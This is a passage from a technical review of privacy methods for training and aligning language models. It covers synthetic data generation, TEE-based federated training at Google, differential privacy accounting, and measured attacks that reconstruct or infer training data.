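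The 68% probably overstates how much the devices' scores contributed. The starting point is DistilGPT2 with no further training, and the experiment has no control in which DistilGPT2 trains on LLaMA's abstracts without feedback from devices. POPri's 2.3-point lead over Private Evolution is a better measure of what preference training adds.

Noise also probably doesn't explain why federated training did so badly. Its accuracy was the same at ε = 7 as at ε = 1, even though ε = 7 requires much less noise. The other methods' accuracy barely changed either. The only result without differential privacy comes from training on all the texts in one place, so the experiment does not separate the effect of noise from the effect of federated training itself.

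Above all, the task was next-word prediction, which matters for a keyboard but is weak evidence of whether a chatbot follows instructions. POPri uses DPO, but its preference pairs are based on which text looks more like users' writing, not on people's judgments of answers. A company could use the method to produce synthetic instructions without collecting real ones, which Yu and colleagues had to do. It would still need good answers to those instructions, and nobody has yet tested an assistant trained this way.

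Each simulated device also held a single abstract or speech. A real phone holds texts on many subjects, so a score averaged over all of them may not describe any of them well.

### What selection cannot supply

Devices can choose only among texts that the generator produces. Hou and colleagues give the example of a user whose texts are all in Spanish when the generator produces only English. The user's device must still score the English samples, and its scores may reinforce a model that is useless to the user. New facts are a problem for the same reason. Private Evolution failed on recent news, as it had on invented creatures. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on its output answered 9.2% of questions about the news correctly, compared with 9.6% before training. POPri changes the generator's weights, but it trains only on text the generator produced.

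Private Evolution also depends on the generator to work at all. McMillan and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, an algorithm learning a distribution of 128-number embeddings needs about 2¹²⁸ times as much data to halve its error. They prove a much better bound for Private Evolution when the generator's variations differ in only a few directions and some of the variations move towards the private data. In their measurements, the output of typical text generators varied in only about 15 effective dimensions.

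Even with a good generator, Private Evolution can lose whole groups of users' texts. Large groups can take all the places if the algorithm keeps only the variations with the most votes, and some groups are left out by chance if it draws survivors at random. McMillan and colleagues construct simple datasets of well-separated clusters on which both rules miss a constant fraction of the clusters. Their version accounts for the distances between candidates when choosing survivors, and provably covers every cluster if the clusters are far apart and large enough. The required size grows with the square root of the number of records, so rare requests can still be lost. On real text, their version was competitive with the older ones and covered more of the data in several settings.

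POPri's scoring rule gives it a related weakness. A sample's average similarity to a set of texts equals its similarity to the average of their embeddings. Adding up the devices' scores therefore ranks every sample by its closeness to a single point, roughly the centre of all users' texts. The most typical of the ten samples for each prompt scores highest, so only the variety of prompts keeps the output diverse. This may be why the synthetic abstracts grew more like the real ones until about the seventh round and then bunched together again. Hou and colleagues attribute the bunching to overfitting and suggest using held-out data to decide when to stop early. In a real deployment, that data would also be private, so the check would need its own share of the privacy budget.

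Each device could instead send its average embedding, which has only 384 numbers, and the server could calculate nearly the same scores from the noisy total. By the same arithmetic, clipping would then shrink the signal much less.

### An audit of the votes

Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, tested how much a curious server could learn from Private Evolution's votes. Their server follows the protocol but replaces 64 of the 8,192 candidate texts with texts designed to attract one known user's votes. It then guesses from the noisy counts whether that user took part. The error rates over a million trials of each case give a lower bound on ε.

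The guarantee was ε = 1.70. With real tweets and business reviews, the strongest attack demonstrated a leak of only 0.68. Real texts resemble one another, so other people's votes help hide the target's. When the target's texts were random strings unlike anyone else's, the attack reached 1.11, about two thirds of the limit. Someone who writes in an unusual way may therefore get less protection in practice than most users, though never less than the guarantee.

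All of this assumes that the software adds the noise it should, which users can't easily check. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found one component of Apple's differential privacy framework running with the protection disabled. The second design tries to make it possible to verify that the noise was added.

### Uploading encrypted data to verified hardware

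A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. It hides the data inside it from the computer's owner, and it can send outsiders a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying exactly which program it is running. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) proposed using TEEs to hold the keys to users' encrypted uploads. On 2 October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a working version for model training, which Daly and colleagues describe in the paper of the same name. The system now trains models for Gboard.

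The system has three main parts. The access policy contains the full text of the training program and digital fingerprints of the software that may run it. The key service, itself a group of TEEs, holds the decryption keys. The public log records every access policy and every version of the key service's software, so outside experts can inspect them. Training then works as follows:

1. A device checks that the access policy and the key service's software are both in the public log.
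2. It encrypts its training data, ties the encrypted data to that policy and uploads it once.
3. When training begins, the key service releases the decryption keys only to TEEs that can prove they are running the software named in the policy.
4. One TEE runs the program and shares the work among others. Google used as few as 14 machines.
5. The program adds noise as it trains and releases only the resulting models.

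Google's engineers start the program and receive its results, but they can't read the uploads or substitute another program. They can supply some settings while it runs, and the published program can limit these. The paper's example policy caps the total privacy loss.

Restarting after a crash can leak information if the program repeats a step. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206. If it restarted from round 190, it would release the model for round 200 a second time with fresh noise, and someone could average the two versions to remove some of the noise. The system therefore allows a restart only from the states saved after rounds 200 to 205.

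The keys also expire, for example after 30 days, so waiting for more uploads leaves less time for training. The system enforces this expiry only on a best-effort basis.

### Why collecting first reduces the noise

In the older system, Google had to train with whichever devices were available. It limited each device to one contribution every six days, but a device that returned regularly could still contribute many times. Privacy accounting has to allow for the most frequent participant, so these devices raised the amount of noise needed for everyone.

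Two numbers describe a participation schedule: the most rounds any device takes part in, and the smallest gap between two of those rounds. When all the data is already on the server, the program can go through it in order. For an English Gboard model, Google had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so one pass took about 1,800 rounds. Over 5,000 rounds, each device took part at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the older system, a device could take part up to eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds.

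The gap matters because Google's training algorithm correlates its noise across rounds, whereas DP-SGD draws independent noise in each round. The noise added in later rounds partly cancels the noise from earlier ones, which leaves less in the finished model. This works better when a device's contributions are far apart. To achieve the same guarantee after 5,000 rounds, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, and the older one would have needed 9.54. Daly and colleagues say these figures understate the improvement, because the wider gaps also allow a pattern of correlated noise that does less harm at the same multiplier.

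Developers can also use the schedule to determine when to stop. With 11.8 million uploads, three appearances per device are enough for about 5,400 rounds. One more round would require a fourth appearance from some devices, and the noise would have to increase for the whole run.

Collecting first also reached more devices. For a Japanese model, the new system gathered data from 17.8 million devices in about six days and used all of it, while 8.5 million devices contributed to the older system over 38 days. The older system also favoured devices that were available often or when few others were, whereas the new one used every upload about equally.

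### The privacy budget in zCDP

Google states these guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a version of the definition that suits bell-curve noise. An algorithm M satisfies it with budget ρ if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every α above 1,

D_α( M(D) ‖ M(D′) ) ≤ ρα

where D_α is the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. A larger α gives more weight to the outputs that reveal most. Releasing one total with a noise multiplier of σ costs ρ = 1/(2σ²), and the costs of separate releases with independent noise add up exactly. A standard formula converts the result into the usual terms:

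ε = ρ + 2√( ρ · ln(1/δ) )

In a live test, Google compared an English model from the new system on 3.5 million devices with the model then in use on another 3.5 million. The new model had stronger privacy, with a zCDP budget of 0.215 instead of 0.641, and took three weeks to train instead of two months. People typed equally fast with both models and corrected the keyboard's suggestions about equally often.

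The new zCDP budget is a third of the old one, but ε falls by less than half. With δ = 10⁻⁸, about 0.1 divided by the number of uploads, the formula gives ε = 4.2 for the new model and 7.5 for the old one. More exact conversions would lower both figures slightly. The reduction is still substantial, since, ignoring δ, an attacker who starts with a 1% belief that a certain device took part could reach 95% under the old guarantee and 40% under the new one.

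### Model size and trust in the hardware

So far, Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, about an eighth the size of DistilGPT2 and an eight-hundredth the size of the generator in POPri. The system removes the phone's limits on model size, but Google's TEEs run on ordinary processors, and larger models need graphics processors. Ge and colleagues found that training language models entirely inside such TEEs took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as private training on graphics processors. Only the newest graphics processors, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support TEEs.

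Ge and colleagues propose a compromise in which ordinary graphics processors calculate the gradients while a TEE adds the noise and rechecks a random sample of the work. This added only 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time. The design lets a company that already has the data prove to a regulator that it trained with the promised noise. It would not hide users' uploads from the company, because the graphics processors handle them unprotected.

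Some alignment methods would already fit within 10 million parameters. A linear reward model like Cho and Sun's needs only a few thousand weights, and DPPrefSyn's five reward models have 100 weights in total. Devices could turn each prompt and answer into an embedding and upload only the embedding, so the TEEs would not need to run a large model. The company could then use the private reward model to label new answers on its ordinary servers. Daly and colleagues report results only for keyboard models, though they have begun to explore other uses, including synthetic data.

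The privacy of the uploads depends on the hardware. Google's system uses AMD and Intel processors, so users have to trust that those companies' designs are sound and that nobody can forge an attestation. TEEs can also leak information through side channels, such as how long a computation takes or its pattern of memory use. *VerifiableFL* (2024) notes that researchers have demonstrated a wide range of attacks on TEEs, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known limitations. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. Hiding this would allow a smaller privacy budget for the same noise, because an attacker would no longer know when a given device took part.

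A successful attack would also do more damage than in the older system, where devices sent changes to a model and secure aggregation combined them before the server could read them. Devices now upload the training data itself, so anyone who defeats the hardware's protections could read what people typed. Differential privacy doesn't help in that case, since it protects only what the program releases.

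One response is to rely on TEEs for fewer guarantees. *VerifiableFL* uses them only to prove which computations took place and keeps no secrets in them, so a side channel cannot leak any. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines TEEs with cryptographic secure aggregation to collect statistics from devices. But secure aggregation only adds up what devices send, so using it for training would mean going back to computing model updates on the devices.

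### Whether this is still federated learning

Under the usual definition, this isn't federated learning, because users' devices upload their raw data. Google researchers proposed a different definition in 2024. Under theirs, clients must keep full control over their data, over which programs may use it and over how those programs anonymise the results, wherever the data is located.

The new definition is defensible because keeping data on the device was always a means of controlling its use, and by itself it let users check little of what happened next. In Google's older system, a determined user could inspect the software on the phone but could not verify what the server did with the updates. The public log lets anyone examine the server's program before a device uploads anything.

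But users get less than "full control". They can refuse to take part, but they can't negotiate the policy, and few could read the program. After the upload, they depend on the key service and the chip makers to enforce their decision. People may not accept that arrangement for some data. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, starts from the principle that only the participants in an encrypted conversation should have access to its content. A hospital that is legally barred from sending out patient records may also be unable to take part, since the ban may apply even if the records are encrypted.

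In practice, Google's system is closer to private training on centrally held data, except that hardware prevents the company from accessing the data. Calling it federated learning could suggest to users that what they type stays on their phones.

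## How much leaks without a formal guarantee

Differential privacy requires added noise, computing time and careful accounting, so there is a reasonable case for lighter measures. A company can strip names and addresses from chats, limit who reads them, leave the data with its owners and train the model not to repeat personal details. Each step makes a leak less likely. A formal guarantee covers the worst possible dataset and the strongest possible attacker, but most users will never encounter either. If real attacks recover little, the drawbacks of adding noise may outweigh the benefits.

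### Removing personal details

Yu and colleagues argue that removing personal details by hand exposes them to whoever removes them, and that automatic tools miss some. To see how much gets through, they took 12,472 Chatbot Arena instructions that the publishers had already filtered and asked GPT-3.5 to flag possible personal details in six categories. They then reviewed 150 flagged pieces of text per category by hand.

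GPT-3.5 flagged more than 6,000 pieces of personal information, and over a fifth of the instructions contained at least one. Many were harmless, such as the names of fictional characters or people in the news. The share that reviewers considered sensitive ranged from 21% for full names to 41% for job titles, so somewhere between 1,200 and 2,500 of the flagged pieces were sensitive. This estimate excludes any that GPT-3.5 missed.

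A job title is rarely sensitive by itself, but several career details together can identify someone. One user asked for a profile summary and listed a current job and location, 19 years at a previous company and two promotions there, the last to marketing director. A former colleague could recognise this person without a name. Newer models would probably find more of these details than GPT-3.5 did. But filters work best on details that the task doesn't need, and deleting this user's career history would leave nothing to summarise.

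### What other participants can draw from a shared model

In *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) say that sharing model updates is less risky than sharing whole datasets, and that without a central store, a single breach is very unlikely to expose everyone's data. They expect attackers to reconstruct only a fraction of the training data, and in most cases perhaps none. However, they warn against assuming that the updates or the finished model are anonymous, and want each project to assess the risk at the start. Britain's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), advises organisations that find such a risk to combine federated learning with other privacy technologies.

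Some developers also expect averaging to protect clients, because the shared model should keep what their data has in common and lose details specific to each client. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* with four clients who trained LLaMA models together for 60 rounds, using each text only once. The attacker was one of the clients and could see every version of the shared model but no other client's update.

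In one test, the attacker had the model write freely and compared the results with the clients' emails, which came from the public Enron collection. After training, about 10% of the samples were more than 90% similar to a training email. In a second test, the attacker had the first 80% of a text and asked the model to complete it. The table shows how often the completion was nearly perfect (above 0.95 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap).

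| Model size | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 51–60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 billion | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 8 billion | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 13 billion | 0.4% | 2.0% |

These are small shares, and some of the completions may be standard phrases or signatures that recur in many emails. But the model also reproduced personal details. Guo and colleagues manually checked the best 30% of reconstructions from the 8-billion-parameter model, which had correctly completed 44 of 118 names, dates, phone numbers, email addresses and web links. After three rounds of training, the figure was 14 of 84.

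Seeing successive versions of the model helped the attacker. Training on a text makes the model assign higher probability to the words in it, so comparing two versions gives a hint about what the clients have just trained on. In the completion test, access to successive versions increased leakage from the 8-billion-parameter model by about 13%.

Guo and colleagues also tested LoRA, which most federated alignment designs use. With LoRA, the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models leaked little, but they also learned little. The 13-billion-parameter model began leaking soon after training started, and the 8-billion-parameter model began later. LoRA therefore seems to reduce leakage mainly by slowing learning, which does not reliably protect a large model that still learns well.

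Adding noise reduced leakage substantially but made the models fit the data worse. The tests used noise multipliers from 0.01 to 0.8. At 0.01, which gives practically no formal guarantee, the model learned better than at 0.2 but leaked more. The experiments covered only ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show how much federated DPO or RLHF leaks.

### Sentences recovered from combined updates

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues recovered whole sentences from the updates themselves in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (November 2026). Their attacker is an ordinary client who follows the rules. The attacker compares the shared model before and after a round to work out the combined gradient, then subtracts their own part. They guess sentences that might have produced the rest, keep those that fit, and subtract those sentences' contributions to make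 others easier to detect.

The size of the round largely determined how well this worked:

- With four clients and 32 film-review sentences each, capped at 16 tokens, the attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly and produced no false ones. The model was Pythia with 160 million parameters.
- With 512 sentences capped at eight tokens, it recovered 41% to 43%.
- Recovery fell towards zero as rounds grew. The largest had 32 clients with 128 sentences each, or about 65,000 tokens.
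- With four clients and eight emails each, it recovered every text when the cap was between 16 and 48 tokens. At 96 tokens it recovered far fewer, and a third of the texts it accepted were wrong.

Secure aggregation would not have prevented any of this, because the attacker uses only the combined update. Clipping the gradients made no difference either.

The attack assumes that clients train the whole model and send plain gradients, which the server simply averages. The full version also needs a model whose attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel, as in Pythia and GPT-J. A reduced version recovered only 38 of about 2,200 sentences across 12 tests on GPT-2, which lacks this design, and seven of 32 from the more recent Mistral-7B.

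Most of the federated alignment designs are harder to attack. With LoRA, clients usually send only adapters for the attention layers, while the attack relies on gradients from the layers that take in and output individual words. The personalised version of FedDPO by Jiang and Sarkar, in which clients send changes to the base model, comes closer to meeting the attack's requirements. But the DPO gradient mixes a preferred answer with a rejected one, and Shrikanth and colleagues tested only next-word prediction. Real chats can also be much longer than the sentences they tested. WildChat conversations average about 2,800 tokens, so 32 of them would exceed the largest round in the experiments.

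Every amount of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced the number of recovered sentences from 100 to zero. They give the noise as a standard deviation rather than a privacy budget, so it is unclear whether a formal guarantee would require more or less noise. Recovery also fell to zero when the server used an Adam-type optimiser instead of plain averaging. They caution that a different attack might get around this optimiser. A different attack might also get around small amounts of noise.

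The EDPS and AEPD hold that reconstruction works only for a fraction of the data. That view still fits large rounds and long texts, but not cases where a handful of organisations fully fine-tune a model on short records, for which the attack recovered most or all of the text.

### Secrets in finished models

A finished model can still repeat its training data even when the updates are kept secret. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding six invented instructions, each containing a made-up phone number or address, to the private data before training their generator. Two appeared once, two appeared ten times and two appeared 100 times.

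They then tried to recover the secrets in two ways: by generating 100,000 instructions without a prompt, and by prompting the model with the text that came before each secret. Without differential privacy, prompting recovered all four repeated secrets, and three of them also appeared among the unprompted instructions. Neither method recovered any secret that occurred only once, or any secret from the models trained at ε = 2.86 or 5.94.

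Yu and colleagues also measured traces too weak to appear in the output. They replaced each secret with alternatives to make 10,000 versions of the instruction, then ranked the versions by how well the model predicted each one. A rank of 1 means the model predicted the version with the true secret best. For each number of copies, the table gives the smaller of the two ranks, which would average about 3,300 if the model had learned nothing about the secrets.

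| Copies in the data | No privacy | ε = 5.94 | ε = 2.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3,566 | 4,142 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,254 | 1,232 |
| 100 | 1 | 698 | 806 |

The first row shows why failed extraction can be misleading. The non-private model never printed either of the secrets that appeared once in its training data, but someone with a list of 10,000 candidates could have used the model to narrow one of them down to 50 candidates.

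Private training protected the repeated secrets much better than its formal guarantee requires. For a secret repeated 100 times, the privacy budget grows from 5.94 to 594, which is too large to guarantee meaningful protection. The ranks of 698 and 806 suggest that a faint trace remained, though with only two secrets, chance alone would produce ranks this low about one time in seven.

These results also support removing duplicates from the data, one of the lighter measures. It would have left only one copy of each secret, and neither method recovered a secret that appeared only once. But six secrets are too few to show that this is generally safe, and exact duplicates are easier to remove than one person's many different messages about the same illness.

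### Membership inference on preference pairs

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. This can be revealing in itself, for example if all the records come from patients at one clinic. Feng and colleagues developed such an attack for preference pairs, called PREMIA. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, use a version that gives each pair the score

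s = [ ℓ_θ(y_w | x) − ℓ_ref(y_w | x) ] − [ ℓ_θ(y_l | x) − ℓ_ref(y_l | x) ]

where ℓ_θ is the average log-probability per token under the trained model and ℓ_ref is the same under the model before preference training. Apart from the averaging, this is the quantity that DPO tries to increase for every training pair. A high score therefore suggests that the pair was in the data.

The usual measure of an attack's success is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect attack gives 100%.

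Gao and Yang used Feng and colleagues' attack to compare private training on real OpenAssistant pairs with DPPrefSyn, which trains the model on synthetic pairs. The DPPrefSyn results below are for the Qwen generator.

| Trained model | Real pairs, no privacy | Real pairs, ε = 4 | DPPrefSyn, no noise | DPPrefSyn, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 73.5% | 70.2% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.4% | 62.9% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
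| Llama-3-8B | 70.1% | 62.0% | 51.0% | 50.5% |

They conclude that private training on real pairs does not protect well enough against the attack, and that DPPrefSyn is more robust. An AUC of 70% is uncomfortable but doesn't violate the guarantee. If we ignore δ, a budget of ε allows an AUC of up to e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 98% at ε = 4. To cap the AUC at 70%, a company would need a budget of about 0.85. Anyone who chooses ε = 4 is relying on real attacks to perform well below the limit, and this one came closer to it than one might hope.

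Gao and Yang say they used 1,000 held-out test examples, but their OpenAssistant test set has only 712. If the extra records came from somewhere else, the attack might have detected a difference in the text rather than membership. This is unlikely to explain much, because the same attack stayed close to 50% on the DPPrefSyn models, which never trained on the real pairs.

### Why a low AUC is not a guarantee

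DPPrefSyn reached the same AUC of about 51% with all its noise removed. That version has no differential privacy guarantee, so the noise cannot be the cause of the low AUC. The AUC is probably low because the model trains only on new text, while the attack tests for direct traces of the original pairs.

DPPrefSyn can also leak information because it drops small clusters of preferences. One comparison can determine whether a cluster's reward model is used, which changes the labels on many synthetic pairs. An attacker who looked for that change could learn whether the comparison was in the data, but PREMIA would probably not detect it.

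The AUC is also an average over records. Suppose an attack identifies one training record in 1,000 with certainty and guesses on all the others. Its AUC would be 50.05%, barely better than chance, but one person would have lost their privacy completely. That person is most likely to be someone with unusual views or circumstances. Differential privacy limits the risk for them too, whatever the attack, while a failed attack is evidence only about that attack and the records it was tested on.

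Restricting access helps against attacks like PREMIA, which need exact probabilities from the model before and after preference training. A chat service that returns only text does not provide them. But the protection disappears if the company publishes the model's weights, and clients in federated learning have the whole model from the start. Hiding the probabilities would not have stopped Yu and colleagues' extraction tests, which needed only generated text.

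### Teaching the model discretion

A model can also be trained to decline to reveal personal details, but this doesn't necessarily remove what it has memorised. Guo and colleagues repeated their attacks on a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B with safety training. It leaked less than the ordinary version but still leaked, especially when the attacker compared successive versions of the model.

Yang and colleagues tried to use preference data to teach a model to withhold private information. They ran DPO on 500 helpfulness and 500 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic-HH, plus synthetic privacy pairs in which the preferred answer withheld an invented identifier and the rejected answer revealed it. The method adds no noise and has no formal guarantee, as they acknowledge.

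Adding privacy pairs had a small effect on helpfulness. The 270-million-parameter model's accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs rose from 57.9% with no privacy pairs to 58.8% with the largest number, while the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 59.8%.

The harmlessness results were less consistent. Accuracy fell steadily from 46.1% to 42.7% in the smaller model. In the larger one, it fell from 44.4% to 43.1% with moderate numbers of privacy pairs, then rose to 48.9% with the most. That last figure varied by about seven points between runs. All these figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so neither model had learned to recognise the harmless answer. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether privacy training makes a competent model less safe.

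The models also gave the invented identifiers much lower probabilities after training on privacy pairs. This is weak evidence about memorisation, because the comparison model had never seen the identifiers and so could not have memorised them. The privacy pairs had also penalised many of the identifiers used in the test. The result shows that the models learned to avoid those strings, but not that they would protect a real user's phone number from elsewhere in the data.

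The membership inference results look better at first. The table gives the AUC for the larger model, overall and for each kind of pair.

| Privacy pairs added | All pairs | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4% | 81.5% | 79.5% | none |
| 269 | 60.8% | 65.9% | 68.1% | 46.9% |
| 538 | 62.9% | 76.7% | 73.7% | 53.9% |
| 1,076 | 59.6% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 49.3% |

The overall AUC fell by about 20 points, but much of the drop seems to come from adding pairs on which the attack does no better than guessing. These pairs all follow the same pattern, so a model that has learned it may score unseen pairs as highly as those it trained on. With 1,076 privacy pairs, the attack was about as successful on the human comparisons as it was with none.

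The smaller additions reduced the AUC for human comparisons by 5 to 16 points. These estimates are rough because each rests on three runs with 17 to 55 training pairs of each kind. The reduction may also have a simpler explanation than the model learning discretion. Every model trained for the same 100 steps, so adding privacy pairs left fewer steps for the human pairs and less opportunity to memorise them.

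## Which part of the data, and how much of one person's, must be covered

Researchers disagree about what a formal privacy guarantee for alignment data should cover. Yu and colleagues protect the instruction, and Jiang and colleagues protect the preference. Gao and Yang, like Cho and Sun, protect the whole record. Others want to protect everything one person contributed, which may be hundreds of records.

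The disagreement is partly about whom to protect. Cho and Sun want to protect the user who wrote the prompt, and they point out that hiding the preference protects the annotator instead.

### Four cases

The table shows whether each privacy unit covers four kinds of private information.

| Private information | One instruction | One preference | One whole record | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
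| A political choice between summaries of a public post | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A patient's question about test results | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An illness that one user describes in 500 messages | Each message only | No | Each message only | Yes |
| A secret about a third person that many users repeat | No | No | No | No |

In the political case, an annotator reads a public post about abortion and picks one of two machine-written summaries, so only the choice is secret. Protecting the whole record covers the choice, but adds noise that the public text doesn't need. The method of Yu and colleagues protects the instruction but leaves the choice exposed, because it adds no noise to annotators' judgements. If the annotator judges 50 such posts, the choices together reveal far more about their politics than any one of them, and only a per-person guarantee limits that.

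The patient's question is the reverse case because the text itself is the secret. Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease, who asks about switching from a named drug to another type. The prompt contains no name, but the details together could identify the writer. The chatbot's answer repeats the diagnosis, the approximate age and the drug, so protecting the instruction alone is enough only if the company discards the real answers, as Yu and colleagues do.

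If one person contributes 500 messages about an illness, a per-record guarantee limits what the model reveals about any one message, but the other 499 still describe the illness. *User Inference Attacks on LLMs* describes attacks that use a few samples of a person's writing to detect whether a model was trained on that person's data. The samples need not come from the training data. People who had contributed a lot of text, or whose text was unlike everyone else's, were the most exposed.

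Suppose 40 employees each ask a chatbot how to treat a named colleague who has returned from a psychiatric hospital. Removing one employee's chats leaves the same secret in the chats of the other 39, so the model could still learn it. The colleague may never have used the chatbot, in which case she has no data to remove. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) makes this argument about secrets shared within a community and concludes that protecting a unit of data is not the same as protecting privacy.

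*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) notes that differential privacy does not prevent inferences about the data as a whole. Differential privacy also cannot distinguish such a secret from something the model should learn. A unit made up of every text about one person would cover the colleague in principle, but the company would have to find all those texts, including the ones that don't name her, and many messages concern several people. In practice, the noise might hide a secret that only 40 people mention, since Liu and colleagues found that private synthetic text lost facts with much more support than that, but differential privacy does not guarantee this.

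### Ten records from one person

A rule known as group privacy turns a guarantee for one record into a weaker guarantee for several. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use it for people who contribute up to k records. If an algorithm has budget ε and allowance δ for one record, then for k records it has

ε_k = kε and δ_k = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

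At ε = 3, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds by at most about 20, ignoring δ. For a group of ten records, ε becomes 30 and the limit rises to about ten trillion, enough for an attacker who began with a one-in-a-million suspicion to become practically certain.

The growth of δ weakens the guarantee further. With the δ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Yu and colleagues used, δ_k would be about 280,000. Since δ is an allowance on a probability, any value of 1 or more permits every possible leak, so the bound provides no protection. Keeping δ_k at 10⁻⁵ would require a δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for each record.

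A similar problem can arise within a single record. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) trained a model on confidential problems by having it write eight solutions for each and rewarding those that a program marked correct. If DP-SGD clipped each solution's gradient separately, removing one problem would remove eight clipped gradients, and hiding the removal would take eight times as much noise, so they combined the eight gradients and clipped the result once.

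With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at ε = 8, this method kept 85% of the improvement from non-private training on MATH (competition problems) and 90% on GSM8K (school problems). Zhao and colleagues state that their guarantee covers a prompt, not a person, so someone who contributed ten problems would have a privacy budget of ε = 80.

The company may have room to tighten its privacy guarantee. Using the noise level for ε = 1 on MATH lowered accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points. Under the group privacy rule, someone who contributed eight problems would then have a total ε of 8. But δ would rise to about 0.025, so the company would also have to start with a much smaller δ.

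### Two ways to protect a whole person

Per-person privacy guarantees for language models predate chatbots. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) trained a small model on text from 763,430 users at ε = 4.6 without losing accuracy. This took about 60 times as much computation, because each training step used data from 5,000 people on average instead of 100.

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, compared two methods for training in a data centre:

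1. Sampling records. The company keeps at most G records from each person, puts them all together and runs DP-SGD on random batches of records. It adds enough noise to hide all G records from any one person.
2. Sampling people. At each step, the algorithm picks people at random and averages the gradients of up to G records from each. It then clips each person's average, adds the averages up and adds noise.

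Earlier work used the general group rule to calculate the noise needed when sampling records, so for a fixed δ, the stated ε rose exponentially with G. Charles and colleagues worked out the exact privacy loss for DP-SGD and found that ε rises almost in proportion to G. This makes sampling records practical, though protecting a person with more records in the training set still requires more noise.

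Sampling people has an advantage when each person's records differ. Suppose someone has four records whose gradients all have length 1. If the gradients point in the same direction, their average also has length 1. If they are all at right angles, the average has length 0.5, so the algorithm can clip at half the length and add half the noise. Sampling records doesn't have this advantage because it clips the gradients individually before adding them.

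The experiments used a 350-million-parameter model and two datasets: 136 million posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users, and 708,241 news articles from 8,759 websites, each treated as a person. When sampling records, the best limit on records per person was close to the median, or about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on the news data. When sampling people, including more people in each step was usually better than including more records from each person.

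Both methods improved on the model before fine-tuning at every budget tested. Sampling people did at least as well as sampling records in every Stack Overflow test, and its lead grew with more computing power. Charles and colleagues found that sampling people helped most when the privacy budget was strict (small ε). However, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), which describes the later, published version, reports that sampling people was usually better, except on the news data when they wanted more privacy or used little computing power.

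Chua and colleagues got results closer to the earlier account. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on emails from Enron employees and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At ε = 1, the best perplexity was 34.0 when sampling people and 34.3 when sampling emails. At ε = 8, sampling emails did better, with 28.2 against 29.9. Perplexity without privacy was 19.5, so protecting all of a person's emails made the model considerably worse with either method.

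Limiting each person's records gives everyone the same protection, but it also discards a great deal of data, including most of the heaviest users' records. The median Enron sender had two emails in the training data, but one had 5,049. With a limit of ten, the company would use only 0.2% of that person's emails.

The budgets that Charles and colleagues report are also not guarantees for the models they trained. On the news data, they calculated ε as if there were ten times as many websites. They also shuffled the data, although the calculation assumes that each batch is drawn independently. They consider this acceptable for comparing methods but warn against reporting such figures for sensitive data.

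### Protecting all of an annotator's preferences

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* protects data per person but treats only the preferences as secret. Its neighbouring datasets contain the same text and differ in all of one person's preferences.

Randomised response is poorly suited to protecting all of one person's preferences together. If each person gives m preferences, the privacy budget for each preference is ε/m. With 50 preferences and ε = 3, each recorded label is correct 51.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of people, the error bound for a linear reward model grows with the square root of m, so asking each person for more preferences makes the bound worse.

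The paper's own method, AUP-RLHF, trains the reward model as follows:

1. It picks a group of people at random and averages the gradients from each person's preferences.
2. A private test checks whether most of these averages lie within a distance τ of one another. If they don't, training stops.
3. If they do, the algorithm drops people whose averages are far from the rest.
4. It averages the remaining gradients and adds noise in proportion to τ.

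Averaging over more preferences per person brings people's gradients closer together, so τ can shrink as m grows. The error bound then falls too, although it is still larger than the theoretical minimum by a factor of d, the number of weights in the reward model.

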